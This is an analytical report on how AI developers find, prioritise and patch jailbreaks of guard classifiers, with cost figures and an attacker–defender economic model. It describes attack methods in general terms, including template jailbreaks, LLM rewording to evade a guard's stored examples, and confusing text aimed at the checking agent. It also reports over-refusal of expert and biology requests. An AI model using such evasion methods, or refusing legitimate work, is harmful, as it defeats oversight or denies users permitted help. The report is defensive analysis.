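Between April and June 2026, staff identified 15 new threats, and the system dealt with 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, so the training data was poor, and the company's staff took over after two failed rounds. A patch made this way works only against attacks for which the developer's own models can write convincing variants.

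Ming and colleagues report full results for six of the threats, three of which were families of jailbreaks. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for those three families, labelled A, B and C, across successive versions of the guard. The score falls when the guard misses attacks or blocks harmless requests.

| Version of the guard | Family A | Family B | Family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any patch | 72.7 | 84.1 | 58.0 |
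| After the patch for A | 96.7 | 86.8 | 57.4 |
| After three more patches for new topics | 95.2 | 87.3 | 66.6 |
| After the patch for B | 96.4 | 98.4 | 68.7 |
| After the patch for C | 96.2 | 97.9 | 97.0 |

Each patch worked against its own family of jailbreaks and did little against the others. The patch for A raised A's score by 24 points, B's by less than 3 and C's not at all. Family C gained about 11 points from the five patches aimed at other threats, then 28 from its own. Patch regions therefore describe how this guard actually behaves, and their edges are fairly sharp. An attacker whose jailbreak stops working has good reason to switch to another family, since earlier patches will have done little to block it.

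The table also gives some evidence on whether old patches last, as Majumdar and Chavan assume in their calculation. Family A's score stayed above 95 through five further rounds of training. This is less surprising because Sangfor trains each version on the earlier examples as well as the latest threat.

The test requests behind these scores all come from Sangfor's customers, except for a few harmless ones that its staff added. To check whether the patches work beyond these requests, the researchers also reproduced one published attack of each kind. The patch for A raised the guard's score on the published counterpart from 75 to 94, although the guard had never trained on that attack. The best unpatched guard from another developer scored 79. The evidence for B and C is weaker. On B's counterpart, an unpatched guard from another developer already scored 97.8, though it was about a third of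 the size. On C's counterpart, the patched guard scored 92.4 and the best unpatched one scored 91.4.

An F1 score can also make a patch look more useful against attackers than it is. The original guard already caught 97.4% of the harmful requests in family B, but its F1 score was low because it also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. After the patch, it caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones. The patch greatly helps customers who send harmless requests in that form, which can make it worth having, but it leaves an attacker's chances almost unchanged.

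### Keeping a store of past attacks

A developer can also extend a guard without retraining. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores about 2,400 known jailbreaks, summaries of 30 research papers on attack methods, and about 900 answers from jailbroken models. One language-model agent compares each new input with the stored jailbreaks and then with the paper summaries. A second agent compares the model's answer with the stored answers. If the second agent catches something the first missed, the system adds the input to the store.

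The researchers tested the system on jailbreaks aimed at three older models, chosen for their weak built-in safeguards. For one of the three, the system detected 93.9% of the jailbreaks, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4, a widely used guard from Meta. The system wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless requests, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. The store already contained jailbreaks made with some of the same methods, so the detection figure doesn't measure protection against unfamiliar attacks.

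In a separate experiment that started with an empty store, the input check caught 3.3% of jailbreaks at first and 80% after the system had processed about 90 of them. The full set contained more than 1,400 jailbreaks made with nine methods, so about ten examples per method were enough for the check to recognise most of the rest.

How much a stored example helped detect related jailbreaks depended on the jailbreak method. For methods that insert each harmful request into a fixed template, a handful of stored examples brought detection close to 100%. Other methods use a second language model to rewrite the attempt repeatedly until it works. The resulting jailbreaks vary much more, and feedback helped far less. Even with the full store and both agents, the system detected only 70% to 91% of jailbreaks made by two such methods, depending on the target model.

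Templates take little effort because an attacker can reuse them, but reuse also makes them easy to block as a group. Rewriting each request takes more computation but produces more varied jailbreaks, so a patch based on a few of them blocks a smaller share. Since computation costs so little, many attackers would probably accept using somewhat more of it per attempt to make the developer's patches less effective.

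### Jailbreaks that change slowly

Many people who use jailbreaks probably copy popular ones rather than design their own. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how much trouble such users cause for a guard over ten months of 2023. Their data set contains 19,650 harmless requests and 3,900 jailbreak attempts, all dated. The harmless requests come from real conversations with a chatbot, but most of the jailbreak attempts are simulated. The researchers took 76 jailbreaks from a website where users voted on which ones worked. For each day they drew ten at random, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing totals, and paired each with a harmful request. Most of the remaining 900 or so attempts came from online forums.

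A guard trained only on the first month of data gradually got worse, missing 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues also retrained the guard every week on new requests, using its own verdicts as labels. At a threshold that wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless requests, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. This retraining used no human labels after the first month, and having people label every request each week gave no better results.

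A guard can learn from its own verdicts because each new jailbreak resembles earlier ones closely enough for the guard to recognise it. Training on that jailbreak then slightly extends the range the guard can recognise, towards the jailbreaks that will appear next. No single update has to cover a whole family, provided that the attacks never change so much in a week that the guard fails to recognise them.

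The result probably overstates the guard's performance, because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 texts. Each text appears roughly 40 times on average with different requests attached, so much of the guard's work after first encountering a text is recognising it again. The result may fairly represent how the guard would perform against people who copy jailbreaks from a website, but it is little evidence of how it would perform against people who write their own.

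Because the guard learns from its own verdicts, it will also train on its mistake if it takes a completely new kind of jailbreak for a harmless request. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that tests what a jailbreak does, regardless of what it looks like. When an input has produced a harmful answer, the detector replaces the request inside it with ten other harmful requests of different kinds and sends them to a separate model. If the answers show at least five kinds of harm, the input is probably a universal jailbreak. When both detectors were allowed to wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, the second missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and the retrained guard missed 0.2%. But the second detector caught some machine-generated attacks that the retrained guard had missed, and a developer could use those as the first examples for a new patch.

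### Attackers who know how the guard learns

All of these results depend on what the attacker knows, and none of them covers an attacker who adapts to the developer's change. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers are unaware of the guard or don't try to get around it. Peng and colleagues prepared their altered attacks in advance, so nobody adapted them to the updated guard. Ming and colleagues tested their guard on recorded traffic and published attacks.

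Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how a particular update works may design attacks around it. They also cite a precedent from image recognition, where attackers have often beaten new defences with properly adjusted versions of older attacks.

Only Chang and colleagues tested attackers who target the update method itself. They took 1,440 jailbreaks and had a language model reword each one, up to 20 times, until it no longer resembled anything in the store. This worked for 232 (16.1%). Only 48 (3.3%) also got past the comparison with the research papers, and 20 (1.4%) then obtained a harmful answer from the target model. The input check caught a larger share of the reworded jailbreaks than of the originals, perhaps because rewording made the underlying strategy plainer or spoiled the attack. In another test, the researchers added text meant to confuse the agent that checks inputs.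 In the worst case, its detection rate fell from 93.1% to 85.9%.

Those figures are encouraging, but the simulated attacker stopped rewording a jailbreak as soon as it got past the stored examples, without checking whether it would also get past the second comparison or still work on the target. A real attacker would keep going until the jailbreak did all three. The AI Security Institute's automated search made about 660,000 queries to beat a strong classifier, far more than 20 rounds of rewording. Even a 1.4% success rate means one success for every 72 jailbreaks, which is practical for anyone who can send 72 harmful requests without losing the account.

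An attacker who knows the method can also predict roughly which attacks a patch will miss. Sangfor's guard handles only single requests or single exchanges, and the jailbreaks in Piet and colleagues' data all fit into one message, so neither result applies to an attack spread over a long conversation. The failure on the rare language is another such gap. Against attackers who look for these gaps, a patch probably blocks fewer related jailbreaks than the published figures suggest, though none of the four studies measures how many fewer. Attackers may also be able to feed misleading examples into the update process. *Rapid Poison* demonstrates this danger, and Ming and colleagues give it as a reason for having a person confirm each new threat.

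A wide patch can still hurt a well-informed attacker who prepares for it. Such an attacker might find several jailbreaks in advance and use them one at a time, so that each patch blocks only the one in use. But if the jailbreaks are rewordings of one idea, a patch that covers the family blocks them all, and the money spent finding the spares is wasted. To avoid this, the attacker has to find spares in separate families, which means paying for several full searches before the first patch arrives.

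## What detection and repair cost the developer, and how long they take

The number of spare jailbreaks an attacker needs depends on how soon the first patch arrives. The exposure window is the time the developer takes to notice a jailbreak plus the time it then takes to repair it. Halving the longer of these delays shortens the window more than halving the shorter one. If a developer needs 20 days to notice a jailbreak and one day to repair it, repairing twice as fast shortens the window only from 21 days to 20.5.

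Detecting or repairing jailbreaks faster costs money. The developer pays once to build a safeguard and again for each patch. A guard classifier adds a continuing expense because it has to screen every request for as long as the model is in service. It also inconveniences customers when it blocks harmless requests.

### Noticing the jailbreak

Successful attacks are rare among ordinary requests, so finding them is expensive. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten in every million requests are successful jailbreaks, and that a monitor flags nine of them along with 0.05% of the harmless requests. The monitor raises about 509 flags, 500 of them false alarms. At five minutes per flag, reviewers need about 42 hours to find the nine jailbreaks. A developer that handles 100 million requests a day would need more than 500 full-time reviewers.

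Developers can save reviewers' time by letting software sort the traffic first, but this may delay detection. Sangfor's system, described by Ming and colleagues, looks for new harmful topics by picking out the conversations that differ most from the guard's training data and grouping similar ones together. Staff see a group only once it contains at least 30 conversations, so a new topic that came up in three conversations a day would take ten days to reach them. Sangfor considers automatic detection too unreliable for new jailbreaks, so its staff collect examples from customers, their own tests, research papers and security forums. They may sometimes find a technique before any attacker has used it on a customer.

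Heavy use also gets a jailbreak noticed sooner. If monitoring has a 2% chance of catching each successful use, it takes 50 uses on average to catch the jailbreak. A jailbreak that a group uses 100 times a day would last about half a day before being caught, while one that someone uses once a day would last about seven weeks.

An early report from an outside researcher can eliminate the delay, but few developers make reporting easy. According to Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes that pay for reported flaws involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the developer grades their findings against criteria the researchers cannot see.

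Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 has less restrictive rules. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers. But the programme pays nothing, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper note that Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well.

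### Building and testing the patch

Google argues that jailbreak reporting programmes are the wrong solution because repairs need long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Sangfor's record supports their view, at least for a small guard model.

A typical Sangfor repair takes 16 hours. Staff spend about two hours confirming the threat and preparing examples. Language models take about five hours to write the training data and three to check it, and retraining takes six hours on eight graphics processors. Two of the six repairs that Ming and colleagues report in detail needed further training, which took another eight hours. Sangfor's older manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat.

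At an assumed $3 per hour for each processor and $100 for staff, a 16-hour repair costs about $344, plus fees for the language models that write and check the examples. FAR.AI spent a similar amount, $278 on average, to find a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two figures come from different systems, but they suggest that an extra patch need not cost a developer much more than an extra jailbreak costs an attacker. Building the original guard took much more work. It used about 200,000 training records, most of them made by Sangfor's security staff.

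Sangfor can move this quickly partly because its tests are automatic. A new guard passes if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new training data. These tests use prepared requests, so they are weak evidence of how well the guard would withstand people trying to beat it.

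Testing with people takes far longer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic paid outside testers to attack four successive versions of its guard. The table shows the number of "high-risk" jailbreaks, meaning those that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

| Version | High-risk jailbreaks found | Test queries | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Live requests refused |
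|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading requests and answers together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last version has the lowest rate of jailbreaks per query, but a single discovery is weak evidence that it is stronger than the third. At the third version's rate, testers would expect about 1.7 discoveries in 198,000 queries and, if discoveries were independent, would have a 48% chance of making one or none. At the first version's rate, that chance would be about 12%.

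Even this inconclusive test took 1,736 hours. At the $108 an hour used earlier for an expert at the AI Security Institute, that much salaried testing would cost about $187,000. Twenty people working eight hours a day would need almost 11 days to finish it. A developer that repeated the test for every patch would leave each jailbreak open for those extra days.

Test results also depend on who does the testing. No tester in the bounty programme found a jailbreak of the third version that produced detailed enough answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A developer relying on the bounty results alone would have overestimated how well its safeguards worked.

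Anthropic also measured refusals by running the last version in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is a good way to find false refusals before customers do, but a month is a long time to wait when attackers are already using a jailbreak. An urgent patch will probably get less testing, leaving customers to discover some of its mistakes.

### Running the guard on every request

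Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers*, from 2025, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. Kumari's *Explained* reports that they cut the success rate in a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. For a service that spends $100 million a year on computing, an extra 23.7% would be $23.7 million, enough for tens of thousands of Sangfor-style repairs, so the cost of running the classifiers would matter far more than the cost of patching them.

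Anthropic reduced the running cost in the third version by screening every request with a small classifier, which passes about 10% of traffic to a stronger one. The small classifier costs about a third as much per request. If the stronger one costs 1 unit per request, the average cost is 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43 units. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because each leads only to a second check.

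Most of that 0.43 comes from the first check, so the last version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the language model already produces while writing its answer. The researchers estimate that, for a mid-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per word-piece, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe therefore adds almost no compute, and it passes on only 5.5% of traffic. Average compute falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous figure, which matches the saving Anthropic measured.

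If the first version in the table added 23.7%, as the 2025 system did, the last one adds only about 0.8%. But savings this large depend on access to the protected model's internal calculations, so a company such as Sangfor that guards other people's models usually can't use a probe. A developer also needs to train a new probe for each new model. Engineering is also a large part of the fixed cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists 29 authors, 14 of whom worked on the infrastructure for running the guard.

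The refusal rate fell less than the headline figures show. The researchers compare the final version's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but when they tested the older design again, it refused only 0.073% of live requests. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. Most of the clear gain since 2025 is therefore in reduced computation.

### How false refusals build up

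Suppose a developer responds to each new jailbreak by adding another filter, and each filter independently blocks a share r of harmless requests. After k patches, the share blocked is 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. If r is 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, 100 patches block about 4.9% of harmless requests, or one in 20. Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted. In a coding session of 50 requests, the chance of at least one wrongly blocked request is 2.5% with one filter and 92% with 100.

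A developer who retrains a single guard can avoid this build-up by resetting the blocking threshold after each update, as Peng and colleagues did. But a guard that must catch more kinds of attack without blocking more requests may miss some attacks it used to catch.

Sangfor's guard shows that repeated patches don't have to increase false refusals. After six updates, it scored higher on five of six general safety tests and only 0.24 points lower on the sixth. The gambling update reduced the share of harmless gambling requests that the guard blocked from 17.8% to 1.5%. When the researchers trained the same update only on examples that were difficult for the old guard, the updated guard blocked 8.8%. False refusals can therefore depend more on how a developer trains a patch than on how many patches it has made.

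Some users can also be refused far more often than the average suggests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model refused 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. That is 180 times the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's earlier guard on ordinary traffic. The two systems are different, but the gap suggests that people asking expert questions are much more likely to be refused.

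Anthropic reduces this burden by sending a blocked request to a weaker model, which it calls a fallback. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top in the independent tests when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but its position fell sharply when testers counted refusals as failures. A user whose request is wrongly refused therefore loses the difference in quality between the two models' answers if there is a fallback, and the whole answer if there isn't.

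Developers may choose to start with too many refusals and reduce them later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Over several weeks, it rewrote the rules that define which requests are dangerous, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. The new version reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, but professional biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for most of their research. A developer can use the same approach with an urgent patch, blocking too much at first to shorten the exposure window and then doing a second round of work to remove the excess refusals.

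Users can report a false refusal only if they know that a safeguard has acted. Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards that limited its help with developing advanced AI models. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible and apologised for getting the balance wrong. It also warned that users might see more false refusals as it adjusted these classifiers to new threats.

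### How fast developers repair real jailbreaks

Sangfor's figure of 16 to 24 hours is the clearest published repair time, but it comes from the company selling the product and covers only the period after staff begin confirming a threat. Leading AI developers rarely say how long their repairs take. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent organisation to publish how many jailbreaks each model has, how severe they are and how long they take to fix.

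Bounty agreements make it hard for outsiders to compile figures on how much detection and repair cost and how long they take. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks bars researchers from disclosing even repaired jailbreaks without express consent, and OpenAI's agreement restricts disclosure of all findings and communications. In ordinary software security, researchers traditionally gave a company a few months to repair a flaw before publishing it. That deadline pushed companies to act and let outsiders see when they had been slow.

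Anthropic said in its June post that it would start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers were using to cripple a power grid. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. This should shorten the delay between a report and the start of work, but it won't help with jailbreaks that nobody has reported.

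A repair time also means little unless someone checks the repair. Sangfor checks its own repairs. Outside checks happen less reliably. For example, the AI Security Institute could not test OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5. US government testers did examine the old and new safeguards on Claude Fable 5, whose repair is the only major one with a detailed public timeline.

### Claude Fable 5 from launch to repair

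In the month before Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. These safeguards made it possible to offer Fable 5 to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

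On 12 June, the US government responded to the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found by imposing export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone. The suspension ended the exposure long before a patch existed. Ordinary customers had been able to use Fable 5 for at most three days, so any attacker who had found the same bypass had at most three days to use it. But the suspension also blocked every legitimate request. If traffic is constant, a classifier that refuses 0.05% of requests would take about 104 years to block as many as a 19-day shutdown. This comparison overstates the loss, because customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

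Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained its new classifier. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The 18 days include the government's review, so they are an upper limit on how long Anthropic needed to build the patch.

Anthropic's claimed block rate means that at most about 1% of attempts get past the new classifier. At 1%, an attacker would need 100 attempts on average for one success. Anthropic says the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The block rate covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier works against altered versions, the harder test that Peng and colleagues used.

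According to Anthropic, testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which suggests that the old ones had not been unusually weak. The new classifier flagged additional harmless coding requests, which Fable 5 sent to Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to refine the classifier later.

It is still disputed whether the bypass justified any of this. Anthropic considers it minor because it only reached into the safety margin. Other models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit. The technology news site Techzine agrees that the bypass was minor at most and calls the government's response outsized, but admits that it knows very little about the details.

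These comparisons are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the technique couldn't, because it might have produced something more dangerous if Amazon's researchers had tried harder tasks. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but only people with the full report can check that. Gleave and Barton-Cooper call it an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak" and argue that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk areas.

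Anthropic thinks developers probably can't block every jailbreak, and Techzine expects the problem to persist because safeguards rely on uncertain judgements about language. If they are right, a government that suspends a model whenever somebody finds a bypass is setting a standard that no developer can meet for long. Governments and developers need some way to decide which bypasses warrant an emergency response.

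### Deciding which jailbreak to repair first

In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 for merely informative findings to 4 for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The Frontier Model Forum's draft, published in November and open for comment until 21 December, is very similar.

According to Tom's Hardware, two of the forum's four scores, added capability and range of tasks, measure severity, while the other two, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, measure likelihood. Each score runs from 0 to 3, and together they produce a final rating from low to critical. Kumari writes that the rating should help organisations decide which repairs to make first.

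Suppose jailbreak A lets an attacker use a model's full hacking ability for many kinds of attack, but only a specialist with a large budget can find it and make it work. For severity, it scores 3 for added capability and 3 for breadth. For likelihood, it scores 0 for ease of finding and 0 for ease of use. Jailbreak B is public, easy to use and works on many tasks, but adds little to existing tools. It scores 1 for added capability and 3 on each of the other measures. Adding the scores would put B ahead, 10 to 6. But the forum uses added capability to set both a minimum and a maximum for the rating, so A could still come first.

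If Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 bypass is right, the bypass would score zero for added capability, because weaker models could do the same thing. On Anthropic's own scale, that ends the assessment and the finding gets a 0. The forum recommends handling a zero through a company's normal policies and security ratings, without treating it as harmless. The bypass took a model offline for 19 days, but either system would have put it near the bottom of the queue if everyone had accepted Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic's critics have reason to want someone else to make that assessment, since a developer benefits from a low score.

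None of the four scores includes repair time, which also affects the best order. Suppose jailbreak A causes 10 units of harm per day and takes ten days to repair, while B causes 4 units per day and takes one day. If a single team repairs A first, A causes 100 units of harm and B causes 44, for a total of 144. If it repairs B first, B causes 4 and A causes 110, for a total of 114. The team minimises total harm by starting with the jailbreak that has the highest ratio of daily harm to repair time, even if another is more severe.

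On Anthropic's scale, reviewers may raise the rating of a jailbreak that will take a long time to patch. That makes sense if a high rating leads the developer to restrict access while it works on the patch. Repairing jailbreaks in order of rating alone would be a mistake, because quick repairs could then wait behind slow ones.

Both systems rate a jailbreak against the tools available at the time, so its rating can fall without any repair. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. This jailbreak would have been severe before the flaw became public in December 2021, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. A developer could use the same test to review its old patches. Removing a patch that blocks only what attackers can easily get elsewhere would give them almost nothing and let more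 harmless requests through.

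## When attacking stops paying: search cost against repair speed

A jailbreak stops earning money for an attacker once the developer repairs it, so a fast repair can turn even a successful search into a loss. Let C be the search cost, V0 the immediate value the attacker gets from the first success, and v the running value, meaning what the jailbreak brings in per day while it works. If the developer repairs jailbreaks at a rate of μ per day, the exposure window lasts 1/μ days on average, so a rate of 0.5 means two days. The attacker's average gain from one jailbreak is

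V0 + v/μ − C.

An attacker who only wants money should search only if this is above zero. Faster repair shrinks only the middle term, because the attacker collects V0 before the developer can react and has already spent C.

Suppose a jailbreak earns $1,000 a day (an invented figure) and nothing up front. In FAR.AI's tests, the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak was about $58 for the weakest model and above roughly $14,000 for the strongest. A $14,000 search loses money if repair takes less than 14 days on average, and a $58 search does if repair takes less than about 1.4 hours. Sangfor's repairs typically take 16 hours, so even if it noticed the jailbreak at once, the attacker would earn about $667. That is more than 11 times the cost of the cheaper search but far too little to cover the expensive one.

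A developer whose jailbreaks cost $58 to find would probably do better to raise that cost than to try to repair each one within an hour. If wider patches and account closures raised the search cost to $1,000, repairs within 16 hours would be fast enough to make attacking unprofitable.

The rule holds only on average. If repair takes ten days on average and is equally likely to arrive at any moment, about a quarter of jailbreaks last longer than the 14 days needed to recover the cost of a $14,000 search. The attackers who found them would profit, even though the average successful searcher loses $4,000. People who hear mainly about the profitable searches may keep trying.

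### A race to find the weakness

The developer can also block an attack before it succeeds. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives the break-even rule for this case. If an attack costs c, brings in b when it succeeds, and is blocked with probability p, it is worthwhile only when b(1 − p) exceeds c.

The two rules can be combined if b is the income an attacker earns from a jailbreak before the developer repairs it. At $1,000 a day and two days to repair, b is $2,000, so the developer has to block more than 97% of attacks that cost $58 each to make them unprofitable. Cutting repair time to 2.8 hours lowers b to about $117, and the developer then has to block only about half of them.

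Majumdar and Chavan model this trade-off as a Stackelberg game, in which the developer commits to a strategy and the attacker sees it before responding. The developer chooses a proactive discovery rate, m, at which it finds and removes a weakness that nobody has used yet, and a repair rate, μ, at which it fixes one already in use. The attacker then chooses its search effort, a. Each unit of effort adds r to the rate at which the attacker finds the weakness, so its discovery rate is ra.

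The two sides race to find the same weakness. If each is equally likely to find it at any moment, the attacker's chance of finding it first is ra/(ra + m). An attacker who would need ten days on average, racing a developer who would need five, wins one race in three. If the developer wins, the opportunity disappears. If the attacker wins, the jailbreak earns v per day until the repair, or v/μ on average. The attacker pays c_A for each unit of effort before the race begins, so the expected payoff is

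(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c_A·a.

More effort always improves the attacker's chance of winning, but by less and less, while the cost rises in a straight line. The best effort is the point at which one more unit adds exactly as much income as it costs:

vrm / [μ(ra + m)²] = c_A.

Writing θ for vr/c_A and rearranging gives ra + m = √(θm/μ). The attacker's best discovery rate is therefore

ra = √(θm/μ) − m,

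or zero if that expression is negative. It reaches zero when mμ = θ, so the developer achieves deterrence, the state in which the attacker's best choice is to spend nothing on searching, whenever mμ ≥ θ.

The rates m and μ are multiplied because doubling m halves the chance that a very small effort wins, and doubling μ halves the prize. An effort of size a has a chance of about ra/m of winning a prize of v/μ, so its expected income is about vra/(mμ). It costs c_A·a, so it is profitable only if vr/c_A is greater than mμ. Later units of effort add less than the first, so an attacker for whom the first is unprofitable should not search at all.

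If mμ is below θ, putting the attacker's best effort into the formula for the race gives the chance of compromise:

1 − √(mμ/θ).

θ measures how attractive the weakness is to an attacker. It rises with the income from a jailbreak and the attacker's skill at searching, and falls as effort gets more expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a jailbreak earns $1,000 a day and each $1,000 an attacker commits adds 0.1 discoveries per day to its search rate. Then θ is 0.1, and the developer deters the attacker if its average discovery time multiplied by its average repair time, both in days, is at most 10. A developer that takes two days on average to repair a weakness has to find weaknesses within five days on average, while one that takes 16 hours has 15 days.

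The next table uses θ = 4, with r and c_A both equal to 1 and time in arbitrary units.

| Developer's discovery rate (m) | Repair rate (μ) | Attacker's discovery rate | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 29% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

When the developer's discovery and repair rates are both 1, the attacker has a 50% chance of compromising the system. Doubling just one of the rates lowers the chance to 29%, while doubling both deters the attacker, as do rates of 4 and 1. Faster repair makes the prize smaller, so the attacker searches less than half as hard. Faster discovery makes the race harder to win but reduces the attacker's search only slightly.

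When the developer's discovery rate rises from 0.25 to 1, the attacker searches harder but succeeds less often. With repair speed fixed, the attacker's effort peaks when m reaches a quarter of the level needed for deterrence. A developer that measures progress by the volume of attacks could therefore mistake an improvement for a failure, even though fewer attacks succeed.

### When deterrence is worth its price

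A developer can always deter the attacker in this game by spending enough. Whether deterrence is worth the spending depends on three more numbers: the cost κ of raising the discovery rate by one unit, the cost η of raising the repair rate by one unit, and the developer's loss L per unit of time that a jailbreak is in use. The developer wants to minimize the sum of its spending and expected loss.

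The cheapest way to deter an attacker usually combines spending on faster discovery with spending on faster repair. Suppose θ is 4, both rates start at 1, and each extra unit of either rate costs 1. Raising both rates to 2 costs 2, while raising only one, to 4, costs 3. If faster repair costs four times as much as faster discovery, raising both rates to 2 costs 5, so the developer should raise only the discovery rate, to 4, which still costs 3. When the cheapest mix raises both rates above their starting levels, κm equals ημ.

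Even the cheapest deterrence can cost more than it is worth. In this example, L = 8, κ = 1.5 and η = 2, and both rates again start at 1. Majumdar and Chavan's formulas give the totals below.

| Developer's choice | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing extra | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Deter as cheaply as possible | 2.31 | 1.73 | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |
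| Minimise the total | 1.09 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 |

Here the developer does better by deterring attacks than by doing nothing, but it does better still by stopping short of full deterrence and accepting that attackers will exploit one weakness in three. Preventing those remaining compromises would cost more than the damage they cause.

Majumdar and Chavan prove that deterrence is the best choice if either κ is at most L/(2θ) or η is at most Lm₀²/(2θ²), where m₀ is the discovery rate the developer starts with. In the example, the limits are 1 for discovery and 0.25 for repair. The discovery limit is the loss that one more unit of discovery prevents just before the attacker gives up. If a unit costs more than that, the developer should stop buying discovery before that point.

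The limit on discovery is easier to interpret after replacing θ with vr/c_A. Deterrence is then worth buying if

κ ≤ ½ × (L/v) × (c_A/r).

The last factor, c_A/r, is what the attacker pays for one unit of discovery rate. In the example, a jailbreak costs the developer twice what it earns the attacker, so the developer should buy full deterrence through discovery if it can find weaknesses at least as cheaply as the attacker can. If the loss is ten times the attacker's gain, the developer can pay up to five times as much as the attacker per unit of discovery rate. The developer has some advantages in finding weaknesses, since its testers can look inside the model and don't lose their accounts.

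L counts only the developer's losses. Much of the harm from a jailbreak falls on other people, so a developer may rationally buy less protection than it would if it had to compensate them. If the total harm in the example is 8 but the developer bears only a quarter of it, the most it would pay for deterrence through discovery falls from 1 to 0.25.

### Investment when attacks continue

If neither condition for deterrence holds, attackers keep searching and the developer may invest in discovery, repair, both or neither. In the example with L = 8 and θ = 4, the developer should spend nothing extra on either if discovery costs at least 2 per unit and repair at least 6. The limit is higher for repair because the first improvement in repair speed is worth three times as much as the first improvement in discovery. Faster repair shortens the compromises that still happen and also makes attackers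 search less.

When the developer pays for both, making repair cheaper can shorten compromises without making them rarer. The table shows the effect of lowering the price of repair while κ stays at 1.5.

| Price of repair (η) | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance of compromise | Average length of a compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 0.61 |
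| 1 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 25% | 0.45 |

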